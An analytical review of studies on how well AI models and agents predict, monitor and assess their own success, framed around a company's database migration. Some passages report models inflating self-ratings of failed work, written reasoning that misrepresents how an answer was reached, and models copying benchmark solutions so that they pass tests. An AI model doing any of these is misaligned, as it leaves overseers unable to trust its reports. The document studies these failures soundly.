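The company could save money by sampling only the agent's plan or its next command. It would then learn how consistently the agent chooses, but nothing about risks that appear only when the commands run, such as a dropped connection.

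It would also have to decide which commands count as the same. Two sentences mean the same if each implies the other, but the meaning of a command depends on what it does to a particular machine. An agent can export the tables to a file and import them on the new server, or it can stream them straight across. These commands share few words but can leave the same data in place. Two copy commands might differ only in the order of the server names, but one would overwrite the customer database with an empty one. Equivalence can also change as the agent works, since "delete the temporary folder's contents" and "delete everything here" have the same effect only while the agent is in the temporary folder.

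Farquhar and colleagues had a milder version of this difficulty with biographies written by OpenAI's GPT-4. If they generated a sentence again, it might be about the person's profession instead of their family, so two versions could differ without contradicting each other. They solved this by splitting the biographies into 150 separate claims and asking questions about each one. Grouping by meaning sometimes failed even on short answers, as when it treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began.

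For a procedure, the company could compare the results of the attempts instead of their commands, for example by checking whether each attempt put the same rows on the new server. This avoids judging whether different commands are equivalent, but the agent has to finish every attempt first.

### Reading the activations

To build a probe, researchers record a model's activations during many attempts, label each attempt as a success or a failure, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. Most of the effort goes into collecting the labelled attempts, and running the trained probe takes little compute. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see its activations, so it cannot train a probe.

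Probes can also fail on unfamiliar tasks. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to their largest model to predict P(IK), its chance of answering correctly. After training on trivia alone, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on story completion. Training on several kinds of task raised the AUROC to 0.75 on word problems and 0.85 on story completion, but story completion was no longer unfamiliar because the extra training included it.

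If a probe can predict errors that the model's output never includes any mention of, the model may represent more about its own reliability than its output shows. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, looked for this in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and also ran one of them in a mode with longer reasoning. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems that each took two to four linked calculations. They replaced a correct result in the record of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one, such as one ten times too large, and let the model continue.

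Probes distinguished altered records from correct ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.985 for every model. But the same probes could not predict which alterations would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The models' stated confidence didn't predict wrong answers either, because it collapsed to two extreme values and the models were wrong about equally often at both.

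Goel and colleagues checked whether the probes had merely memorised the problems. When they tested each probe only on problems it had not been trained on, its AUROC changed by at most 0.003. They also tested probes on kinds of mistake the probes had not been trained on, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91.

Another result makes it less clear that the models "know" about the mistakes. A probe on layer 0, which represents the tokens before the model processes them, already had an AUROC of about 0.91 when it used an average over the whole text. Much of the signal may therefore come from the altered numbers themselves. The chance-level prediction of failure may also be based on few cases, because even with correct records the models in their standard mode got only 23% to 31% of final answers right, and the alterations lowered this by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

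The database move is more like the tasks in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026), which tested three open coding models on 200 command-line tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 Python problems, with up to ten turns per task. The models were small by current standards, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters.

Mammen and colleagues tried two methods. One measures how far the activations shift from one stage of an attempt to the next. The other averages the activations from the end of each action and trains a probe on the result. They compared both with a figure based on the average token probability and with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses 48 features of the token probabilities over the whole attempt.

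| Method | AUROC over nine combinations of model and task type |
|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.45–0.70 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.58–0.80 |
| Shifts in activations | 0.62–0.79 |
| Probe on actions | 0.65–0.84 |

In each of the nine combinations, the better of the two internal methods beat both alternatives, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.84. This comparison slightly overstates their advantage, because a company would have to pick a method before seeing the results. The action probe beat Holistic Trajectory Calibration in eight of the nine combinations, and the other internal method beat it in five.

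Mammen and colleagues were careful to test the probes only on attempts not used for training, to remove tasks with faulty reference answers, and to leave out the final "submit" command so that the probes could not use it as a clue. But they did not compare the probes with verbalised confidence, P(True) or repeated sampling, so the results do not show that the activations contain more information than the agent would have given if asked. They also did not test whether a probe trained on database queries works on Python problems.

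These scores also may not reflect self-knowledge, because each AUROC compares attempts at different tasks. A probe could have scored well just by detecting which tasks were hard, like the pooled predictors of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues.

### Is the number a form of introspection?

If a model is introspecting, its stated confidence depends on its own state and not just on general knowledge about which questions are hard. Kadavath and colleagues found weak evidence of this, as their models had a small advantage in predicting their own answers. Kumaran and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by changing activations and checking whether the stated confidence changed.

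Researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The model might have worked out its confidence only when it reached the request, or it might have done so earlier, right after the answer. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break just after the answer cannot depend on the later request.

When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations at that line break with those from a low-confidence question, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Activations from another high-confidence question had much less effect. They also cut the connection between the line break and the place where the model produces its rating. This changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control connection. Cutting the direct connection between the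 question and answer and the rating had no more effect than the control.

This is good evidence that the model forms an assessment of its answer before anyone asks for one, and that its stated confidence partly depends on that assessment. The assessment also contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence was still slightly worse than the answer's average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in any stronger sense.

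The answers in the experiment were only a few tokens long. Before a database move, the model has no answer to assess yet, so it must form any advance estimate at least partly in some other way.

Miao and Ungar argue that models' activations contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. They studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one model, a probe's readings of the activations had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered questions correctly over 50 tries. Stated confidence depended on a different combination of activations. The directions for the two combinations were almost perpendicular, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. In another version of this comparison, where the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence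 in the same response, the similarity was −0.63, so the two directions were partly opposed.

Near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they sound, because activations have thousands of dimensions and most pairs of directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular. Two perpendicular probes can also give similar readings if the activations they use tend to rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar's practical result is more convincing. They used the probe's reading to adjust the model's stated confidence and improved its calibration by a factor of four to seven. But training the probe required labelled answers, and a correction fitted to past results might have achieved part of the improvement without access to activations.

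None of these experiments shows that a model can correctly explain its number. If the company asks why the chance of success is 85%, the agent generates more text, which can give a plausible reason that had no influence on the estimate. Goel and colleagues cite 2023 papers in which Turpin and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer. In the experiment with swapped activations, confidence fell even though the trivia question and its answer stayed the same, so an explanation based on them could not have accounted for the fall.

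The company can test a stated reason by changing the fact behind it. Suppose the agent says its confidence is only 85% mainly because the new server might run an incompatible version of the software. An engineer can confirm that the versions match, tell the agent in a fresh session, and ask again. If the agent still says 85%, the software version probably wasn't what kept the number down.

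## Can a system tell before it starts whether it will succeed?

Before the database move begins, the agent has no finished work to judge, so it can only predict whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tests how well language models predict their own success and what happens when they act on those predictions.

### Predicting success on 1,140 programming tasks

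In the first experiment, each model read 1,140 short Python programming tasks and estimated its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. It was told not to solve the task yet, and that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. In a separate session, the model attempted the task, and its code counted as working if it passed the tests.

Every model was overconfident despite the warning. Most were still better than chance at discriminating between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. Barkan and colleagues compared models within three families, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, and ordered each family by general ability. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as ability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. The other two families showed no such trend. However, discrimination started low in the Claude family,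 and most Claude models discriminated worse than several Llama and GPT models.

The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025 and about a year older than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If the Claude trend has continued, Anthropic's current models may be better at predicting whether they will succeed, but the trend is based on only a handful of models.

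The models also had to answer without any hidden reasoning, because they could have used it to solve the whole task first, and their answer would no longer have been a prediction. A company's agent would normally reason before it answers, and it could not complete a database move by reasoning alone. Reasoning may help less than one would expect, though, since models that reasoned did no better in a third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, which used longer tasks.

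### When is a task worth attempting?

An agent that can decline a task needs a rule for when to do so. Let R be the gain from a success, C the loss from a failure and p the chance of success. If declining costs nothing, the agent should attempt the task when the expected gain is positive:

pR − (1 − p)C > 0, which is the same as p > C/(R + C).

With $10,000 to gain and $50,000 to lose, this gives the earlier threshold of 83% for the database move. If a failure cost only $1,000, the threshold would be about 9%. The threshold rises if the company has a good alternative. If an engineer could do the move instead, for an average gain of $5,000, the agent should attempt it only if p is above (50,000 + 5,000)/60,000, or about 92%.

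How much harm overconfidence does depends on the threshold, the chance of success above which a move is worth attempting. If the threshold is 83%, an agent that always overstates its chances by 10 percentage points will accept some moves that lose money on average. If it is 9%, the same overstatement hardly matters, because almost every move is worth attempting. A company that knew about this bias could correct for it by requiring a stated 93% instead of 83%.

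### Nine contracts for a dollar each

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned a dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar, so accepting was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 50%. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. The earlier contracts and results remained in its context, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

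The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed. Nine contracts can be solvable or unsolvable in 2⁹ = 512 different patterns, and Barkan and colleagues used each pattern once. (For GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the tasks that did not fit.) Half of all contracts were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted everything would break even, as would one that declined everything. If a is the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and b the share of unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

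0.5a − 0.5b,

which is at most 50 cents.

GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and earned almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted far too many contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was one of the more capable models tested.

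The models that earned more had become more cautious, but only slightly better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Caution alone can raise earnings if a model's estimates already separate the two. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on solvable contracts and 75% on unsolvable ones. It discriminates perfectly, but both estimates are above 50%, so it accepts everything and breaks even. If a few failures lead it to accept only contracts above 80%, it earns the full 50 cents per contract without having learned anything new about the tasks. For a model that could not discriminate at all, a and b would be equal, and it would earn nothing however cautious it became.

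No model fully corrected its estimates. After eight contracts, all the models still predicted that they would succeed on more than half, though on average they could solve only half. They also got no feedback on whether they could have solved the contracts they declined.

The contracts were easier to judge than real work would be. Because the models had all solved and failed the same tasks, a model could have earned the maximum just by predicting which tasks were hard for all of them. The selection left out tasks that only some models solved, where a model would need to estimate its own ability.

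### Good choices from bad numbers

The models might have earned low profits because they ignored their own sensible estimates of success, or because they acted sensibly on bad estimates. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold in the estimated chance of success that explained each model's decisions, allowing it to vary with how much money the model had won or lost so far. Nearly all decisions fitted such a threshold. The models were approximately rational given their estimates, and they chose badly because the estimates were too high.

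The thresholds also show how a model weighs gains against losses. At its threshold p, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no winnings accepts a contract only when it estimates its chance of success at above 80%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4, which means the model gives losing a dollar four times as much weight as winning one. Barkan and colleagues found that every model was risk-averse in this sense. This risk aversion explains why a small fall in the estimates could produce a large fall in the number of contracts accepted.

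The models could also have made the same decisions by correcting for their own overconfidence without changing the estimates they stated. After failing half the tasks it had given an 80% chance of success, a model would be right to require an estimate above 80%, even if it weighed gains and losses equally. The models may also look more consistent than they are because each wrote its estimate immediately before its decision. The experiment does not show that a model would use such an estimate if nobody asked for one.

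### Terminal tasks

Moving a database is closer to the tasks in *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), where agents type commands into a computer's terminal to configure systems, repair software and process data over many steps. The study compared GLM-5.2, a large model that anyone can download, with Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a personal computer. It used two benchmarks, TBLite, which has 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89.

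Suvarna and colleagues averaged five estimates from each model for every task. The models saw only the task description, whereas the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could search the code before answering. Each model then attempted each task 32 times, which measures its true chance of success much better than a single attempt would. In the table, the average estimate is the success rate plus the overconfidence.

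| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Average estimate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

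All three models succeeded less often on the harder benchmark, and their estimates fell by most of that amount, so their overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. The estimates reflected the added difficulty but were too high on both benchmarks.

Their estimates for individual tasks were less useful. On TBLite, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had stated its own success rate for every task, it would have scored 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. Part of the difference arose because the models overestimated their chances on average. Subtracting a model's average overestimate from all its estimates lowers its Brier score by the square of that overestimate, which here gives about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. Even then, the estimates were hardly better than a constant. A more flexible correction might improve them further. Suvarna and colleagues did not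 report AUROC, which would have directly measured how well the estimates separated successes from failures.

Two tasks show how uneven the estimates were. On a task involving the machine-learning tool MLflow, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. On a task involving a login system, both models predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times out of 32 and Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

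Models may be especially confident when they are about to make something up. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, how confident they were before they reasoned about a question. Their confidence averaged 84% on questions where they then invented an answer, higher than on questions where their reasoning failed.

GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest downloadable models, but it is weaker than the best commercial systems, which complete up to 87% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. It was the least overconfident of the three models, so the leading systems may be even less overconfident, but one large model and two small ones are too few to be sure.

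### Too sure on hard tests, not sure enough on easy ones

People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described in 1977 and psychologists call the hard–easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 11 language models. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The models dated from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

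Across all the tests, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where they got 59% right. On science trivia and reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

Those tests differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed one in which only the difficulty changes. In LifeEval, a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true chance. On average, the models stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0%.

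In these tests the models stated their confidence along with an answer, usually after reasoning about it, so the results are only indirect evidence about estimates made before a task. Other studies suggest a similar insensitivity to difficulty. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy for 12 models was about 20 points on standard tasks and 42 on hard ones. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success.

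### How much of the effect is an artefact?

A hard–easy effect can appear by chance when the same attempts are used both to decide which tasks are hard and to score the estimates. Suppose an agent moves each of 100 databases four times, every attempt has a true 50% chance of success, and the agent always states 50%. Its estimates are then correct, and no database is harder than another. By chance, about 31 databases will have at most one success. If the company calls these databases hard, their success rate is only 20%, so the agent looks 30 points overconfident on them, and it looks 30 points underconfident on the roughly 31 databases with three or four successes. To avoid this, the company can use some attempts to sort the databases by difficulty and others to score the estimates. LifeEval avoids this problem because the life tables fix the difficulty before any model answers.

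A lack of information can also produce the effect. Suppose half the moves succeed 80% of the time, the other half succeed 20% of the time, and the agent cannot distinguish them. If it states 50% for every move, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are 30 points too high for the hard moves and 30 points too low for the easy ones.

If a forecaster is calibrated and its estimates have a correlation of ρ with the true chances of success, then for each point the true chance falls, its estimates fall by ρ² points on average and its overconfidence grows by 1 − ρ² points.

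| LifeEval | Correlation ρ | Growth in overconfidence if calibrated (1 − ρ²) | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Six other models | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The match is rough because all the figures are averages over several models, but it suggests that most of the hard–easy effect in LifeEval is weak discrimination measured in a different way. Michael and colleagues give a similar explanation, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

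The artefact still matters because the six weaker models had information on how close each guess had to be and used it poorly. They were also overconfident overall, stating an average chance of 66.5% when the true chance was 52.8%, and the formula cannot explain that gap. The reasoning models stated 53.5% against a true 54.2%.

Because of this effect, any single figure for overconfidence also depends on how hard the test is. Researchers usually choose benchmarks on which models still fail often, because a test that every model passes cannot show which is better. A company that gives an agent mostly routine work may therefore see less overconfidence than the benchmarks suggest, or even underconfidence. If the company then gives the agent harder work, the earlier results will make the agent's new estimates look more reliable than they are.

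### How long the work will take

When a task has a deadline, success also depends on how long the task takes. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three current agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects. It then ran each task in a separate session without a time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error |
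|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | factor of 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | factor of 3.8 |

These newer agents overestimated how long their work would take, whereas people tend to underestimate it for their own work, a mistake psychologists call the planning fallacy. So the agents are not optimistic about everything, although the models that Barkan and colleagues tested expected to succeed more often than they did.

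With a typical error of a factor of 2.6, a forecast of two hours could easily mean 46 minutes or more than five hours. The forecasts grew roughly in proportion to the actual times, so much of Sol's error was a consistent overestimate by a factor of about three, which a company could correct. The correction might not last, because an agent's speed depends on the computers that run it and on how much reasoning it does. Each agent did each task only once, so some of the error is due to chance.

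An earlier post from the same project, *your agents are not time aware* (August 2026), shows that forecasts can be poor even when their average is close to the actual average. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to recreate existing programs from scratch without seeing their source code. Both tended to predict about an hour and a half whatever the program. Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Opus 4.8 was no better than GPT-5.5 at telling long jobs from short ones, but its usual guess happened to be near its usual time. In later runs with Opus 5 and Sol, giving the agents documentation or letting them explore the program first did not make their forecasts more accurate.

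The forecasts seem to reflect more than memorized information about how long people take. Across a wider set of tasks, Fable 5's forecasts for a skilled person were about four times as long as its forecasts for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could not determine where the forecasts come from.

The August post also examined how well agents judged their own programs. After finishing, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated their work about 20% too high on average, and gave high ratings even to programs that failed. In the later runs, Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving itself more than 90 out of 100 for programs that scored below 50. Opus 5 usually underrated its work, for example giving itself 86 for programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

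Opus 5 may underrate its work partly because of the hard–easy effect, since a program that passes nearly every test can hardly be overrated. When Opus 5 and Sol tried to recreate the PHP programming language, a task too hard for either, both rated their work at about 70. Opus 5's true score was 7 and Sol's was 14.5, and both had access to the full record of their work when they rated it.

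## Does the estimate improve during the work or after it?

An agent that has started or finished a task has evidence it lacked beforehand, such as error messages, half-copied tables and the result itself. If it used this evidence well, its estimates would become more accurate as it worked, and a company could rely on the agent's late estimates even if it ignored the early ones. In experiments so far, estimates have improved in this way only for some models and some tasks.

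### One hundred programming tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. A typical solution changes about 107 lines of code in four files. Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task, and a second agent on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. For the estimate after the work, the second agent received the task and the finished patch, already applied to the code. It could search the code but not run it, because running the tests might have given away the answer.

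| When the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After a quarter of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After half | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

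GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.5 were about as overconfident after seeing the finished patch as they had been at the start. Gemini 3 Pro became less overconfident, but it had started by giving nearly every task a 99% chance of success. The Brier scores of the ordinary reviews were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. If each model had stated its own success rate for every task, it would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

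Across the three models, 72% of the failed patches received an estimate of 70% or more in the ordinary review, so a company that checked only patches with lower estimates would have missed most of the failures. The opposite mistake was rare, as only 11% of estimates for successful attempts, counting every kind of estimate, were below 30%.

The reviewers had to judge the patches by reading alone. A company's agent would have an easier task after moving a database, because it could count the rows on both servers. An agent that can test its work may therefore do better than these reviewers did.

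### Was the earlier estimate better?

The pre-work estimates separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, although the agent had strictly less information when it made those estimates. The table gives AUROC, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
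| After, ordinary review | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After, looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

None of the differences between the first two rows is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three are in the same direction, but three independent comparisons would agree a quarter of the time even if there were no real difference. And these comparisons are not independent, because all three models worked on the same 100 tasks. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement after the work. It does show that a finished patch did not make the outcome obvious to these models.

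They suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent put the chance of success at 45% and said the main risk was having to know the exact name of a setting inside Chromium, the software underneath the browser. After the work, the reviewer noted that the logic seemed sound and gave the patch an 82% chance of success, but it failed. A single chosen example cannot show how often this happens, but it resembles the agent forecasts in which a model identified the right risk and then gave it too little weight.

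### Confidence that falls for good and bad attempts alike

During the work, average confidence fell for all three models. Confidence fell in 71% of the attempts by GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% of those by Opus 4.5. But average confidence in the attempts that later succeeded stayed within 5 percentage points of that in the attempts that failed, so the drop would be little help to the company in spotting attempts that were going wrong.

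Opus 4.5's confidence fell a little more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). If the company had stopped every attempt in which confidence was below 50% at the halfway point, it would have stopped most of this model's attempts, including about the same share of successful attempts as failed ones.

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model whose AUROC rose during the work, from 0.49 to 0.64, and with 22 successes that could be chance. The same estimates seem to improve when judged by calibration alone. The average estimate from Opus 4.5 was 10 points too high at the halfway mark and 10 points too low at three quarters, so it must have matched the true success rate of 27% at some point in between. Its AUROC was 0.52 at both marks, which is close to guessing.

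It is not clear why the estimates fell and then jumped back up once the patch was finished. An attempt that is three quarters done may look incomplete to a reader. The estimating agent also had instructions to consider signs of confusion, which may have drawn its attention to false starts that the working agent later corrected.

The company would also have trouble deciding when to collect such estimates. Lin and colleagues point out that nobody knows how long an attempt will be until it ends, so nobody can tell when an agent is halfway through. A live monitor has to ask for an estimate at fixed steps, such as every tenth command.

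### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewer to look for problems, such as unusual cases, ways to fail and gaps, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. The reviewer had to report what it found before estimating the chance of success. The calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. The reviews took nearly twice as many steps and cost 52 cents each instead of 23.

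In one case, a patch for the online catalogue Open Library was supposed to make a new book identifier appear in search results, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible addition to the list of fields that the program fetches and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and noticed that a later function would drop the field before anyone saw it, so it gave the patch a 25% chance.

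On a test where most patches fail, a model can improve its calibration by finding real bugs or by lowering every estimate by the same amount, which requires no insight into the patches. To tell the two apart, the study compared how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that did not.

| Average drop when the reviewer looked for bugs | Successful patches | Failed patches |
|---|---|---|
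| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the reviewer's estimates for good and bad patches alike. Subtracting 12 points from the ordinary estimates would have the same benefit. A statistical correction fitted to past results did much better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. But when estimates barely separate good patches from bad ones, such a correction moves nearly all of them close to 35%.

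The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed patches, which suggests that they found real faults. The evidence is weak, though, because differences at least this large would appear about 18% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro and 9% for Opus 4.5 even if the instruction had no such effect.

Combining the estimates from before and after the work gave mixed results. Taking the lower of the two reduced the ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.32, but taking the higher gave its best AUROC, 0.68. The models were also often wrong when they agreed. Before the work, all three were on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, and they were right about only 13% of those. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44 tasks and were right about 38% of them. This accuracy rose mostly because they shared fewer mistakes, as the number of tasks on which they agreed and were right rose only from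 about 11 to 17.

### Do models favour their own work?

A model might overrate its own patch because it recognises its own style. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had two of the models, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, review each other's patches. Both gave GPT's patches a higher chance of success. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's.

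They read the first result as a model preferring its own work and the second as a model preferring the other's. A simpler explanation is that both reviewers preferred GPT-5.2-Codex's patches, which succeeded more often in the main experiment (35% of the time, compared with 22% for the other model's). Each model also overrated the other's patches, so both would have been overconfident even without a preference for their own.

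### What if the tests are wrong?

All these figures depend on the benchmark's tests, many of which are faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading.

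To see how much difference this could make, suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were broken. In the case most favourable to the models, the tests rejected a correct solution on every attempt at a broken task, which would add 30 points to each success rate. A more moderate assumption is that the tests rejected every solution to a broken task, but the agents actually solved these tasks as often as the others.

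| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Moderate assumption | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| Most favourable case | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Even in the most favourable case, the ordinary reviews were too optimistic on average, by 8 points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 25 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4 for Opus 4.5. A random sample of 100 tasks could easily contain 21 to 39 broken ones, and the gap would disappear at 34 for Opus 4.5, 38 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 55 for Gemini 3 Pro. But the most favourable case is very unlikely, since it requires an agent to have solved every broken task while failing about half or more of the sound ones. Under the moderate assumption, the ordinary reviews were 22 to 46 points too high.

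It is less clear whether the reviews that looked for bugs were overconfident. Under the moderate assumption, the estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.5 were only 11 and 8 points too high, and in the most favourable case they were too low. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that ordinary reviews are overconfident than it is for any exact amount of overconfidence remaining after a search for bugs.

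Faulty tests also tend to lower a reviewer's AUROC, but they explain little of the poor results here. Under the moderate assumption, and if reviewers rate patches for broken tasks like any others, GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC of 0.58 for ordinary reviews would have been about 0.60 with correct labels.

Some errors in the recorded success rate make a model look less overconfident than it would be on new work. The Decoder reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Copied solutions pass the tests, so they raise the recorded success rate.

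### An estimate after every action

Barkan and colleagues asked for estimates far more often. In their third experiment, ten models (counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two) worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of bugs in real Python projects. Each agent could use its tools up to 70 times. After every use it estimated its chance of solving the task within that limit, and after submitting its solution it looked back and gave a final estimate.

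All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know the tasks. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after their first action.

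The Sonnet models at first got better at telling the tasks they would solve from the tasks they would fail, and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. It rose more slowly on the tasks they would fail, but it kept rising, until they separated the two less well than they had at the start. Several of them improved markedly again when they reviewed the solution they had submitted. For these models at least, the final review added information, unlike the ordinary reviews on SWE-bench Pro. The models that reasoned did no better than the others, and some did worse.

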